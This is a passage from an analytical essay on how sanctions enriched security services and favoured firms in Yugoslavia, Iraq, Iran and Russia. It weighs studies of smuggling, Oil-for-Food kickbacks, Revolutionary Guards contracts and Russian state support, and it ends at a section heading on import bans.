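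The new government inherited the Special Operations Unit, an armed formation of State Security. On March 12, 2003, more than seven years after the trade sanctions ended, assassins shot dead the reformist prime minister, Zoran Đinđić. The Geopost reports that Milorad Ulemek, a former commander of the unit, is serving a 40-year sentence for his part in the killing. Courts also convicted members of the Zemun clan, a Belgrade crime gang.

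This did not give them control of the government, which responded with mass arrests and disbanded the unit, though Strazzari notes that serious doubts remained about the rest of the security apparatus. We also cannot clearly trace the assassination to the embargo. State Security had used criminals for more than 20 years before 1992, and the unit's men would have learned to work together by fighting in the wars, even without the embargo.

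### Sanctions or war?

Wars produce smugglers and armed gangs even where trade is free. To separate the effects of sanctions and war, Andreas compares Yugoslavia with Croatia, which also went to war and came under the same arms embargo but could still trade legally in civilian goods. He finds substantial criminalising effects in Croatia too, though they were weaker and covered a narrower range of activity.

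In Croatia, these ties formed largely around weapons. Strazzari reports that the Croatian authorities bought 100,000 rifles from East Germany shortly before its regime collapsed, and that politicians from Herzegovina with a stake in the ruling party demanded freedom to run their illicit business, which often involved arms. Émigré groups connected with a new smuggling route from South America later profited from the privatisation of public companies. But importers could still bring petrol into Croatia legally, so fishermen had less reason to smuggle it by boat, and a customs chief was less likely to become one of the most important men in the country.

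The location of the fighting strengthens Andreas's argument. Between 1992 and 1995, there was fighting in Croatia but little in Serbia and Montenegro. If combat were the main cause of criminalisation, it should have been worse in Croatia.

The two countries also differed in ways unrelated to trade. Serbia had inherited much of the federal security apparatus and its criminal contacts. Its government also raised money by taking citizens' savings, partly through private banks that offered very high returns on foreign currency and then collapsed. One of these schemes began in 1990, before any sanctions. The historian Kosta Nikolić, in an article on Arkan, treats international isolation as one cause of the blurred line between the state and criminals, alongside older habits, ethnic mobilisation and abrupt economic change. With only one comparison country, it is impossible to say how much each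 cause contributed.

Bosnia is evidence against giving comprehensive sanctions most of the blame. Its government faced only the arms embargo, yet it relied on Sarajevo's gangsters to defend the city because it had no professional army, according to a 2002 talk by Andreas that the Wilson Center published as *Criminalized Conflict*. Some wartime suppliers joined a new elite close to politicians and the security apparatus. Hajdinjak's (2002) study of smuggling in Southeast Europe, *Kontrabandnite kanali v Jugoiztočna Evropa*, also says the wars had a decisive effect on the region's criminal networks.

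War and an arms embargo were therefore enough to win criminals official protection. The ban on civilian trade probably extended officially protected smuggling to petrol and other everyday goods and gave many more officials something to sell. Andreas also suggested that the profits gave some people an interest in prolonging both the war and the sanctions.

### Iraq's surcharges, kickbacks and smuggled oil

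Iraq became a customer for Yugoslavia's smuggling expertise. On October 12, 2002, NATO troops raided an aircraft factory in the Serb part of Bosnia and found documents on illegal arms exports. International Crisis Group's *Arming Saddam* (2002) concludes that Belgrade's elected government had not ended the extensive violations of arms sanctions that began under Milošević.

By then, Iraq had been under comprehensive sanctions for 12 years. From late 1996, the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let it export oil to pay for food, medicine and other necessities. Iraq chose its customers and set the price, subject to UN approval. The customers paid into an escrow account, from which Iraq could spend only under UN supervision. Saddam's officials could therefore decide who traded with Iraq but couldn't freely use the proceeds, so they looked for ways to turn their control over who could trade into cash.

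One way Iraq got money outside the escrow account was to keep the official oil price low and ask buyers for a secret surcharge. If a barrel was worth $25 and the official price was $24.50, a buyer could pay Iraq a 25-cent surcharge and still make 25 cents.

Iraqi officials had suppliers overcharge for imports. A company selling goods worth $10 million might bill the escrow account for $11 million and hand the extra million to Iraq as a fee for transport or after-sales service. The supplier lost nothing, because the extra million came out of funds meant for Iraqi civilians.

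The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by former US Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, investigated both practices for the UN and published its findings in *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). The Indian magazine Frontline gives the main figures. Between September 2000 and September 2002, 139 of the 248 companies that bought Iraqi oil paid surcharges totalling $228.8 million. Of the 3,614 companies that sold humanitarian goods to Iraq, 2,253 paid kickbacks totalling $1.55 billion, including $1.02 billion for after-sales service and $0.53 billion for inland transport.

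Hsieh and Moretti (2006), in *Did Iraq Cheat the United Nations?*, estimated the oil bribes from prices rather than documents. They compared the price of Iraqi oil with that of close substitutes before and during the UN's Oil-for-Food programme. Iraqi oil became unusually cheap once the programme began. The discount was larger when the oil market was volatile, which made cheating harder to detect, and it shrank after the UN restricted Iraq's power to set prices. Their central estimate is that Iraq collected $1.3 billion in bribes, about 2 per cent of its oil revenue.

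That is more than five times the total surcharges the Volcker inquiry found. The difference may be bribes that investigators never found. But prices show only how large the rent was, so the economists had to assume how much of it Iraq received. Hsieh and Moretti's 2005 working paper, an earlier version of the work, put the whole rent at $5 billion and Iraq's share at between $0.7 billion and $2 billion. The oil buyers and their middlemen would then have kept at least $3 billion. Iraq may have intended some of this. *Oil for What?* (2005) finds that countries with seats on the Security Council received more of the underpriced contracts, although it cannot prove that Iraq was buying votes.

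Iraq earned much more by smuggling oil outside the programme than by cheating within it. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the inquiry's final report put Iraq's income from smuggled oil at $11 billion, about six times as much as the surcharges and kickbacks together. The oil left by truck, pipeline and ship, much of it for neighbouring states whose governments had agreed to the trade, and the payments did not pass through a UN account. The size of this trade is uncertain. *Scandals of Oil for Food* (2004), an article from the Middle East research group MERIP, cites an American government estimate of $5.7 billion. The buyers of the smuggled oil were UN member states, and the article warns against confusing the policies of member states with the failings of UN agencies.

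Volcker told the U.S. Senate that the regime had received close to $2 billion from manipulation of the programme. The smuggling income also went mainly to the government. These figures don't show how much the government then passed to Saddam's guards, intelligence agencies or family.

Sanctions probably lost Saddam Hussein a great deal of money but gave him more power over Iraqis. Legal sales under the UN's oil-for-food programme came to more than $64 billion, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*. Without sanctions, the government could have spent all of that as it liked. Instead it had perhaps $13 billion outside UN control. Meanwhile, most Iraqis had become poor enough to depend on food rations, which the government's own ministries handed out in much of the country.

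### Shadow economies across many countries

Statistical studies of many countries suggest that Yugoslavia and Iraq were not isolated cases. *Searching in the Shadows* (Early and Peksen, 2019) argues that sanctions make legal business less worthwhile, so firms and workers move into the shadow economy. It uses global data for 1971 to 2005 and several methods to check the direction of causation, and finds strong evidence that sanctions enlarge shadow economies.

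*The Effects of Economic Sanctions on the Informal Economy* (Petrescu, 2016) reaches the same conclusion from data on 147 countries over 46 years. The effect is larger when sanctions have strong international support, which fits Kaempfer and Lowenberg's argument that wide participation pushes trade into illegal channels. The effect is similar for trade and financial sanctions. Petrescu also finds more robbery and corruption in sanctioned countries.

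Both studies depend on estimates of the shadow economy, which people deliberately hide. Economists often infer its size from signs such as the demand for cash. But if sanctions cut off a country's banks, people will use more cash for legal purchases, and the shadow economy may appear to grow when it hasn't. Petrescu's data also have large gaps. A complete set for 147 countries over 46 years would have 6,762 observations, and she has fewer than 2,000, pieced together from about a dozen earlier studies.

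Lynch avoids these estimates by using bank records. He measures the share of a country's recorded foreign deposits held in 18 tax havens and compares each country with itself in years with and without sanctions, while allowing for trends common to all countries. After controlling for factors such as income and natural resources, he finds that the haven share is 1.8 percentage points higher in a sanctions year. Because the share in one year partly carries over to the next, his model implies an eventual rise of about 4 points if the sanctions stay in place. However, some of his other tests suggest that the effect is mainly short-term.

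Lynch describes this link as causal, but the study's design doesn't support that claim. A war or coup can both bring sanctions and prompt the rich to move their savings abroad. Adding the controls reduces the sample from 205 countries and territories to 140. When he separates sanctions by type, trade and financial measures are each only weakly significant, and arms embargoes and travel bans show no clear effect. The list of havens includes Switzerland, Singapore and Ireland, where plenty of ordinary business takes place.

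None of these studies measures how much money security services received. Growth in a shadow economy doesn't show who profited, because it can come from a colonel taking over a port or a laid-off teacher selling cigarettes on the street.

### When smuggling weakens the state

Smuggling can enrich private traders at the government's expense. At the Arizona market in northern Bosnia, a huge bazaar that grew up beside a former NATO checkpoint, contraband sales cost the state an estimated $30 million a year in lost taxes, according to the Wilson Center. About 20,000 people made a living from the market. Petrescu finds that sanctions have a smaller effect on the shadow economy once she allows for government spending. This suggests that shadow economies grow partly because a government short of money provides less, which gives people less reason to obey the law.

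Smuggling revenue can also finance a regime's rival. Montenegro charged $10 on each case of cigarettes that smugglers moved through its territory. Its leader, Milo Đukanović, broke with Milošević in the late 1990s. The two later disputed who should patrol the borders, and Belgrade's security services were on the losing side. Strazzari interprets this dispute as partly a struggle for control of the cigarette traffic.

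Private traders may not keep their independence, though. Lynch recounts that when North Korea's food distribution system broke down in the famine of the 1990s, people survived through markets and cross-border trade that the government could do little to stop. The government has since regained control of much of this trade, and private traders now have to buy the favour of officials. The case shows that officials can come to profit from a black market they failed to prevent, although sanctions did not cause the famine.

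A state can also lose revenue while its officials gain. According to Serbian police quoted by the news agency IPS, customs officials let cigarette shipments into the country unchecked until 2000, and street sellers paid no duty or tax. Serbs smoked about a billion packs a year, and the companies whose shipments went unchecked kept the profit.

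## How Iran's Revolutionary Guards gained contracts and oil sales under sanctions

Iran has been under American sanctions of some kind since 1979, far longer than the trade embargo on Serbia and Montenegro, which lasted about three and a half years. The table shows the main measures in force as the Revolutionary Guards built up their business.

| Period | Main sanctions on Iran |
|---|---|
| 1979–2006 | Mostly American measures, including, from the mid-1990s, penalties on foreign companies that invest heavily in Iranian energy |
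| December 2006–2009 | First UN sanctions, aimed at nuclear and missile work; Washington lists the Guards and their main construction company in October 2007 |
| 2010–2015 | UN, European and American measures spread to energy, banking and oil exports |
| 2016–early 2018 | The nuclear agreement lifts many of these, but American sanctions on the Guards remain |
| From May 2018 | The United States leaves the agreement; its oil and banking sanctions return by November, and it lists the Guards as a terrorist organisation in April 2019 |

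### From road building to private ports

When the Iran–Iraq War ended in 1988, the Guards had engineers and heavy machinery that they no longer needed at the front. Parliament passed a law allowing them to use this capacity to rebuild the economy, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state* (Jalilvand, 2026) argues that President Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani also wanted to steer the Guards away from politics by giving them work, partly so that they would not sabotage his efforts at reconciliation with the West. The news site IranWire quotes Rafsanjani as saying in 2013 that his government gave the Guards' engineers projects such as roads, and that this benefited both the country and the Guards.

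Khatam al-Anbiya, the Guards' construction and engineering conglomerate, was founded in 1989 according to Radio Zamaneh, or in 1990 according to *Assessing the Domestic Roles of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guards Corps*, a study from the American research organisation RAND. One of its early projects was the Karkheh dam, which the Guards took on in 1994. The conglomerate began importing the raw materials and equipment it needed, then began importing consumer goods and building its own ports to finance its operations. IranWire reports that it did all this without informing the government.

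Accusations of smuggling also predate the nuclear sanctions. Mehdi Karrubi, speaker of parliament from 2000 to 2004, indirectly accused the Guards of running 60 illegal jetties. The RAND study calls such claims fragmentary and anecdotal, and finds no independent way to check them. Much of the alleged trade did not depend on sanctions. Smugglers could profit by taking petrol out of Iran because the government subsidised it, and by bringing in alcohol because Iranian law bans it.

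In May 2004, in a case unrelated to sanctions, the Guards used force to remove a foreign competitor. The Turkish company TAV and its partners had won the contract to run Tehran's new international airport, and the Guards' own engineering firm had reportedly lost out. On opening day, Guards citing security concerns parked vehicles on the runways and shut down the computers, and the first scheduled flight had to land in Isfahan. According to *Iran's Revolutionary Guards* (Bazoobandi, 2019), TAV had to withdraw, and the government gave the project to Guards affiliates without a new tender.

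### Contracts without tender under Ahmadinejad

Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a former Guardsman, became president in 2005. The next year, Khatam secured deals worth at least $7 billion, according to the U.S. Government's *Designation of Iranian Entities and Individuals for Proliferation Activities* (2007). One was a $1.3 billion contract for a 900-kilometre gas pipeline to the south-east. The oil ministry waived the tender, saying that poor regions needed gas urgently and that bidding would take more than a year.

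Another deal, worth $2 billion to $2.5 billion depending on the source, covered phases 15 and 16 of South Pars, a giant offshore gas field that Iran shares with Qatar. Khatam had bid with a foreign partner, which then pulled out. Khatam's deputy director, Abdolreza Abedzadeh, told an Iranian newspaper that officials decided to award the contract "without the formalities" because there was no time to repeat the tender. Khatam signed in July 2006, five months before the first UN sanctions, but American penalties on energy investors were already in force and may be why the partner left.

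Officials said that Khatam charged low prices and had skilled engineers. A businessman who had lost a contract to a Guards affiliate said Khatam's prices were low because it could borrow the Guards' equipment, use conscripts as unskilled labour, and count on ignoring cost overruns once it had won. Twenty-nine private contractors wrote to the government to protest.

Ahmadinejad's government also changed who awarded the contracts. *Iran*, from the trade publication Energy Intelligence, reports that Ali Vakili, the new head of the company overseeing South Pars, had no experience managing energy projects. Its sources expected the president's allies, including Khatam, to get more contracts.

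The largest single purchase came in September 2009, when the government sold 50 per cent plus one share of the state telecommunications company for about $7.8 billion. The buyer, a consortium called Etemad Mobin, belonged to the Guards' cooperative foundation, according to the state news agency cited in Reuters' *Iran group buys 50pc stake in telecoms firm* (2009). The authorities had disqualified one bidder on security grounds (Business Recorder's *Iran Guards group buys 50 percent stake in telecoms firm* (2009)). The only remaining rival was a group led by an investment company formerly called the Basij Loan Institution, after the Guards' militia (Siasat's *Iran makes its largest privatisation deal*). With little competition, the winner paid 3,409 rials a share, about a quarter of one per cent above the base price of 3,400.

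Reuters noted that private businesses had shown little interest in Iranian privatisations while the country was under sanctions. Sanctions may therefore have reduced the number of bidders, but Iranian officials put the company up for sale and then excluded a willing buyer. An official investigation into the consortium's links with the Guards opened within weeks. State television later reported that the Guards' foundation would give up its shares, but did not explain the terms.

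### Gas projects after Shell and Repsol

The best evidence that sanctions brought the Guards new business comes from South Pars in 2010. Shell and the Spanish company Repsol had negotiated over phases 13 and 14 for more than eight years. Under political pressure from Washington, they did only studies and surveys and kept their spending below $20 million a year, the level at which American sanctions could apply. Iran's oil ministry eventually lost patience and gave the phases to a consortium of Khatam and local firms, according to MEED's *Iran awards South Pars gas deal to Revolutionary Guards*. The month before the award, the Guards had said they were ready to take over energy projects if Western companies stayed away.

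The UN Security Council put sanctions on Khatam itself on June 9, 2010. Six days later, Iran signed contracts worth $21 billion for six phases of the field, with Khatam among the winners. MEED had reported that Khatam would receive five of the six phases, but RFE/RL says that groups led by IDRO, a holding company for state-owned industry, and the energy firm Petropars won some of the contracts. Those two groups were not part of the Guards, so at least some of the work that foreign companies had left went to the civilian state.

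A month later, Khatam withdrew from phases 15 and 16, the project it had won without tender in 2006. The work was only half complete, according to the Middle East Economic Survey's *IRGC Withdraws From South Pars 15-16* (2010). Energy Intelligence had reported earlier that Khatam was still looking for partners to fund the project, but neither sanctions nor incompetence has been established as a cause of the withdrawal. When foreign companies left, Khatam lost competitors but also possible sources of money and technology.

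In April 2011, an Iranian state company awarded Khatam two more gas fields without a tender. The deal was worth about $970 million, although Khatam had to supply the investment itself (Platts Oilgram News (2011)). Khatam also received pipeline contracts worth $2.6 billion. Business Recorder's *Iran Revolutionary Guards firm gets big pipeline deals* links these contracts to sanctions that had left many foreign companies unable or unwilling to compete.

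### Rouhani's attempt to push the Guards back

Hassan Rouhani won the presidency in 2013 and again in 2017, promising a more competitive economy, and his government had some early success. After the nuclear agreement, it opened bidding on projects that had previously gone only to the Guards, including parts of a high-speed railway in 2016, according to *Trump's Sanctions Have Solidified the IRGC's Economic Empire* by Ghaffari, who was an analyst at an Iranian-American advocacy group. *Revolutionary Guards see its economic strength sapped*, published by Gulf News in 2017, describes a crackdown that was eroding Khatam's business.

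Even so, the Guards could profit when foreign companies returned. In 2016, South Korea's SK Group and the Turkish company Unit International won a $3 billion contract to build five power plants. MAPNA, which Bazoobandi describes as a Guards affiliate, got no part of it, and an official inspectorate began investigating the tender. Unit then signed a $7 billion oil and gas deal that included another Guards affiliate, and after that the power plant contract could go ahead. The two deals were formally separate. Bazoobandi infers a connection from their timing and from what people in the industry say about such bargaining.

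Rouhani complained in June 2017 that privatisation had taken part of the economy from an unarmed government and given it to an armed one. In January 2018, his defence minister said the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had ordered the armed forces to sell businesses unrelated to their mission. A senior Guards commander replied that all the Guards' projects were relevant to their mission and that Khamenei had approved their construction work. Majidyar (2018), in *Khamenei's ruling unlikely to loosen IRGC's grip on Iran's economy*, doubted that the order would lead to any real transfer. Khatam was then working on ten very large projects, and its commander said $25 billion had been allocated to them.

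The United States left the nuclear agreement that May. Ghaffari argues that the withdrawal discredited Rouhani, vindicated the hard-liners who had told Iranians not to trust Washington, and ended the effort to contain the Guards. After the terrorist listing in April 2019, all members of parliament wore Guards uniforms in solidarity, including reformists who had criticised the Guards' role in the economy.

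The political reversal is plausible, but Ghaffari's other evidence is weaker. A September 2019 poll found that 63 per cent of Iranians wanted the Guards involved in construction and other economic matters, but he gives no earlier figure for comparison. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that deposits at Ansar Bank, which served the Guards, rose by 4 per cent after the United States tightened sanctions on it. If that figure is in rials, the deposits would have lost value after inflation.

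We also do not know whether Rouhani would have succeeded if sanctions had not returned. Majidyar was sceptical four months before the United States left the agreement, and the Guards had kept their biggest projects throughout the years of relief. Khatam was still working at South Pars in early 2025, when it signed a contract to build platforms to maintain pressure in the gas field.

### How the Guards came to sell oil

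The Guards entered the oil trade partly because the government could not pay them. Around 2013, sanctions were making it hard for Iran to export oil, and the budget was short. According to Richard Nephew, a former American official who tracked the trade, the government began giving the Guards and their foreign arm, the Quds Force, crude oil instead of cash. They had to find a buyer, ship the oil and get the money to its intended recipients. The National Iranian Oil Company received a separate allocation to sell.

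Oil given in place of cash isn't necessarily extra income. If the government owes a security service $1 billion and gives it oil that sells for $1 billion, the service is no richer than if it had been paid in cash, and it has taken on the risk that the oil will be seized. But it now has its own customers, tankers and accounts abroad, which the finance ministry may not be able to see.

Reuters described the arrangement in December 2024, after interviewing more than a dozen people. Most of the oil goes to independent refineries in China, and the Guards use front companies to deal with them. One was Haokun, a Chinese company run by former military officials, which kept handling the Guards' oil after Washington sanctioned it in 2022. Iran's main tanker company carries some of the crude out to sea and pumps it into ships that the Guards operate, which helps disguise its origin. According to intelligence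 documents seen by Reuters, the Quds Force opened a secret headquarters for oil smuggling in 2020. Its first staff included Rostam Ghasemi, a former oil minister whom the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2010, when he commanded Khatam.

Nephew says the Guards succeeded because the national oil company's staff knew about oil but not about evading sanctions. He describes the Guards as "much, much better at smuggling, just terrible at oil field management". This fits the earlier model of an embargo, in which the profit goes to whoever can evade it most cheaply.

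The Guards' lower prices make it less clear that they gained oil sales through skill. A source in the China trade told Reuters that the Guards sold at $1 to $2 a barrel less than the state oil company's trading arm, because buyers took a bigger risk dealing with a listed terrorist organisation. Two Western sources put the average discount at $5, which would cost $10 million on a cargo of two million barrels. The Guards may still have been the better sellers if they sold oil that nobody else could. But if the state company could have sold the same oil, giving it to the Guards cost Iran money, and their growing share reflected political favour more than skill.

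Six specialists told Reuters that the Guards controlled up to 50 per cent of Iran's oil exports, compared with about 20 per cent three years earlier. Three based their estimates on intelligence documents about Iranian shipping, and the others on tracking tankers and companies linked to the Guards. Reuters could not establish the exact share, and the estimates may not be independent, since some of the specialists could have seen the same documents. "Control" is also vague when a state tanker carries the oil for part of the journey.

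The US Energy Information Administration estimates that Iran earned $37 billion from oil in 2021 and $53 billion in 2023. If the Guards sold 20 per cent of the oil in the first year and 50 per cent in the second, their sales rose from about $7 billion to $27 billion, while other sellers' fell from about $30 billion to $27 billion. The Guards' true gain was probably smaller, since 50 per cent is the top of the range. These figures are also revenue, not profit.

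### Why nobody knows the Guards' share of the economy

Analysts usually put the Guards' share of national output at between one-third and two-thirds, though no reliable estimate exists, according to bne IntelliNews' *Divesting business assets of Iran's military vital to saving economy says Rouhani*. AIPAC (2007), a pro-Israel lobby group in Washington, said that nine Guards companies controlled up to 40 per cent of the economy. Jalilvand gives no percentage because the data are too poor.

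Some of the figures come from very loose reasoning. Bazoobandi starts from an International Monetary Fund publication that put the shadow economies of developing countries at 35 to 44 per cent of official output between 1988 and 2000, and concludes that the Guards are responsible for half of Iran's economic activity. To get there, Bazoobandi treats an average for developing countries as a measurement of Iran and in effect assigns the whole shadow economy to the Guards. An Iranian member of parliament claimed in 2007 that a "mafia" using invisible jetties controlled 68 per cent of the country's exports. This is hard to believe, because Iran's main export was crude oil, and the state company sold most of it openly at the time.

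Counts of Khatam's workforce vary widely depending on who is included, so conflicting figures could all be honest. One of its commanders told interviewers in the 2000s that about 25,000 people worked for it, a tenth of them members of the Guards. In 2018, its chief said that nearly a quarter of a million people worked on its projects, according to the Middle East Institute. The 2017 article in Gulf News gives nearly 1.5 million, including subcontractors.

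Estimates in money have the same problem. Gross domestic product counts the value each firm adds, not its sales. If Khatam wins a $1 billion contract and pays $800 million to subcontractors and suppliers, it adds at most $200 million. An estimate based on the contract would overstate its contribution fivefold, or more if the work takes several years. Analysts also have no agreed list of Guards companies. The Mostazafan Foundation, a huge charitable conglomerate, answers to the supreme leader but had a former Guards officer as its director in the 2000s, so analysts could reasonably include it or leave it out.

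Iran's multiple exchange rates are another source of error. At July 2020 rates, converting dollar oil sales to rials at the licensed exchangers' rate instead of the official one would make them look more than five times as large relative to an economy measured in rials.

### Did sanctions cause the growth?

We don't have reliable figures for the Guards' share of the economy over time, so we can't check whether it rose and fell with sanctions. We can instead look at how they got each part of the business.

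Patronage explains much of the Guards' economic expansion. Rafsanjani brought them into construction, and Ahmadinejad's government gave them contracts without tender and sold them the telephone company. This happened before the harshest sanctions, and most of it would have been possible without any. Forozan also emphasises the Guards' rise after the 2005 election in a doctoral thesis, *The Military in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Jalilvand attributes their expansion first to political patronage under Ahmadinejad and later to the takeover of projects that international companies had abandoned because of sanctions.

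The strongest case against sanctions is in *How Sanctions Work* (2024), by the anthropologist Narges Bajoghli, the political scientist Vali Nasr, the economist Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and the policy analyst Ali Vaez. The book argues that four decades of sanctions strengthened the Islamic Republic while weakening and impoverishing its population. According to a review in Phenomenal World, *Who Benefits From Sanctions?* (2024), the book argues that the Guards and the businesses aligned with them escaped this impoverishment.

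The book draws on dozens of interviews with officials, business figures and ordinary citizens. These are good evidence of how Iranian firms coped and who seemed to be prospering, but they can't show how large the Guards would have become without sanctions. The review also notes that the book leaves out the smuggling economy, where the Guards are supposed to have made much of their gains.

Iran's economy also grew under sanctions, with output outside the oil sector rising 26 per cent between 2011 and 2021, according to the review. A Guards company could therefore have grown by a quarter without taking business from other firms. Other groups also gained influence. With less oil revenue, the government depended more on taxpayers, bondholders and factory workers, and the reviewer notes that workers' protests regularly won concessions.

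Sanctions did displace foreign firms. Without American pressure, Shell and Repsol might well have developed phases 13 and 14, and Khatam would have been a subcontractor at most. But sanctions only created the vacancy, and a different government could have given the work to Petropars. Ali Vakili, who announced Khatam as the replacement, was an inexperienced manager whose appointment had led observers to expect contracts for the president's friends. The deal required both sanctions and patronage, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each one caused.

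American officials blamed the Guards for this displacement. In the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps* (2010), under secretary Stuart Levey said that the Guards were "displacing ordinary Iranian businessmen in favor of a select group of insiders". The statement also announced new sanctions on Khatam's subsidiaries. The RAND study had already warned that an organisation more interested in monopoly than competition might gain from a closed economy.

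The effect of sanctions is clearest in the oil trade. If Iran could have sold its crude openly, it would have had much less use for front companies and mid-sea transfers, and its government would have been better able to pay the Guards in cash. But stricter sanctions did not always bring the Guards more business. American oil sanctions were most effective in 2020, when Iran earned only $16 billion from oil. Bazoobandi found in late 2019 that the Guards' work in evading sanctions had declined. A senior Iranian source quoted in The Japan Times' *Iranian Guards business empire to win* (2026) likewise says that the American campaign after 2018 left less room for evasion and made illicit networks more expensive to run. The Guards' reported share of exports grew most between 2021 and 2024, when the sanctions were still in force but Iran was exporting far more oil.

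## How Russia compensated sanctioned firms and reassigned foreign companies

Even without smuggling, a government can protect a favoured firm from sanctions by compensating it for its losses. Russia did this on a large scale after 2014. Economists have measured the results from company accounts, which nobody has managed for the Guards' businesses in Iran.

Suppose sanctions cost a favoured firm 70 a year because it can no longer borrow abroad or buy some foreign equipment. A state bank then lends to it below the market rate, which saves it 50 a year, and a ministry gives it a contract that pays 40 more than a rival would have charged for the same work. The firm ends up 20 better off than before the sanctions, while taxpayers and the bank's other customers are 90 worse off. The country as a whole still loses 70, but the firm the sanctions targeted bears none of the loss. A cash subsidy works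 in the same way. If the state bank has limited funds, other borrowers may also be unable to get loans.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union sanctioned firms and individuals close to the government. Full blocking sanctions froze some targets' Western assets, while narrower sectoral sanctions mostly cut others off from long-term Western finance. Nigmatulina (2023), in *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, lists some of the favours that followed. Bank Rossiya, the first company the United States blocked over Crimea, got the sole contract to service Russia's $36 billion domestic wholesale electricity market. Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned construction company, got the contract for the bridge to Crimea. The government also nationalised another bank, Promsvyazbank, and gave it the job of compensating defence firms for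 their losses from sanctions.

### Sanctioned firms compared with their neighbours

To see whether these cases were typical, Nigmatulina used the accounts of more than 600,000 firms in Russia from 2012 to 2020. She compared changes in firms after the United States sanctioned them with changes in unsanctioned firms in the same narrow industry, allowing for different trends among large and small firms. The sanctioned group included subsidiaries in which a sanctioned owner held at least a 50% stake.

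After sanctions, the targeted firms had on average 38 per cent more capital than the comparison would predict. In an earlier version, Nigmatulina (2022) estimated that they had 35 per cent more capital and 21 per cent more revenue. In another version, Nigmatulina reported that sanctioned state-owned firms gained 60 per cent more capital. Profits also rose.

The accounts also suggest where the help came from. Among firms that sold to the state, the value of sanctioned firms' contracts rose by about 40 per cent relative to other firms'. Sanctioned firms' short-term loans rose by about 10 per cent, with no clear rise in long-term loans. They also became slightly more likely to receive a subsidy, but the study can't reliably estimate the size of the subsidies because it had usable data for only 12 sanctioned firms.

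This support made the economy less efficient. Even before 2014, the firms that were later sanctioned had more capital than their output justified, and the state then directed more to them. Nigmatulina estimates that this lowered Russia's total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by between a third of one per cent and one per cent.

Sanctioned firms that had supplied the military gained more capital and revenue than other sanctioned firms. This could reflect favouritism towards the security sector, or these firms may have grown because Russia was rearming, and might have done so without sanctions. The 38 per cent gain is relative to unsanctioned firms, and probably overstates how much sanctioned firms grew, because any contract they took from unsanctioned firms counts twice, as a gain for one group and a loss for the other.

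### Government favour or cautious banks?

In *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*, the economist Ritt Keerati found a similar pattern but explained it differently. Keerati compared 650 sanctioned companies with 7,946 others operating in Russia between 2013 and 2016, all with at least $50 million in assets at the start. The sanctioned companies shrank 29 per cent less than the others. For instance, if an unsanctioned company's assets fell from $100 million to $50 million, a sanctioned company's would have fallen to about $65 million.

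In Keerati's account, sanctions at first worked as Washington intended and almost stopped the targets' new borrowing abroad. These large companies then turned to Russian banks, which did not have enough money to lend to everyone. Interest rates rose, and the banks gave priority to big borrowers that seemed likely to survive a recession. Smaller firms that had never borrowed abroad lost their credit. Sanctioned companies could therefore gain relative to other Russian firms even if no official set out to help them.

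The Russian central bank roughly doubled its loans to banks in 2014, from 4.8 trillion to 9.8 trillion roubles. Keerati calculates that the extra money would have added 3 to 8 per cent to the assets of the three largest sanctioned banks and about 8 per cent to those of the other banks, so it did not favour the sanctioned ones. The gap between sanctioned and unsanctioned companies narrows only to 20–24 per cent after allowing for state ownership, strategic status and managers' political connections.

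Nigmatulina replies that the state dominates Russian banking, so it probably supported sanctioned firms directly through the banks. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a state bank might favour a sanctioned oil company either because the Kremlin told it to or because its managers expect the Kremlin to rescue the company if it gets into trouble. Keerati accepts that political support and commercial caution can reinforce each other. Smaller borrowers lose out in either case. But if caution is the main reason, financial sanctions could have the same effect in a country whose government does not want to protect the targets.

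### Why another study found heavy losses

In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) found that sanctions hurt their targets. They matched the American and European lists to nearly 600 firms and more than 2,000 subsidiaries around the world, and compared each with unsanctioned firms in the same country and sector. Relative to these peers, the average target lost about a quarter of its revenue, more than half of its asset value and a third of its employees.

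Firms that the Russian government considered strategic largely escaped the effects of sanctions. Ahn (2022), in a presentation also called *The Sword and the Shield*, reports that strategic status offset the whole effect of sanctions on revenue and about half of the effect on assets and employment. Only 40 of the 584 sanctioned companies were on the government's strategic lists, so these estimates rest on a small group. Some of the lists date from 2015, after the first sanctions, so the government may have listed firms because it had already decided to rescue them.

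Ahn and Ludema model the protection as a bargain between the government and a firm that supplies it. If the government needs the firm's output badly enough, it can credibly threaten to nationalise the firm. It then takes all of the firm's profit and, in return, covers its losses. Write c for the firm's cost per unit, q for its expected sales to the market and g for its expected sales to the government. When sanctions raise c slightly, the losses per unit of increase are:

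| | Firm loses | Government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation is not a credible threat | q | g |
| Nationalisation is a credible threat | 0 | q + g |

Consider a firm that sells 60 units to the market and 40 to the government. When its costs rise by 1 per unit, the firm loses 60 and the government loses 40 if the firm is unprotected, but the government loses all 100 if it is protected. The protected firm's owners still don't get rich in this model, because they have no profit left.

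Ahn estimates that protecting strategic firms cost Russia $77 billion, on top of $95 billion in visible damage to the sanctioned firms. The total equals about 7.5 per cent of Russia's 2013 output. Ahn extrapolates these figures from averages, so they could be far off. Still, they suggest that sanctions cost the government money even where they seem not to have hurt the firms they targeted.

The three studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest.

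| Study | Firms covered | Years | Sanctioned firms relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigmatulina | More than 600,000 in Russia | 2012–2020 | 35–38% more capital, depending on the draft |
| Keerati | 8,596 in Russia, each with at least $50 million in assets | 2013–2016 | Assets shrank 29% less |
| Ahn and Ludema | About 81,000 in 77 countries | 2012–2016 | Revenue down a quarter, assets down by half; strategic firms largely spared |

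About a quarter of the firms in Ahn and Ludema's sample were outside Russia. Some belonged to sanctioned Russians whose foreign assets Western governments had frozen, and Moscow could do little for a company in Cyprus that could no longer use its bank account. Nigmatulina gives this as one reason for the different results. She also argues that Ahn and Ludema's data end too early to capture the full effect of state protection. That second reason is less convincing, because Keerati used data ending in the same year and still found that sanctioned companies did better than their peers.

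### Why import bans were harder to offset

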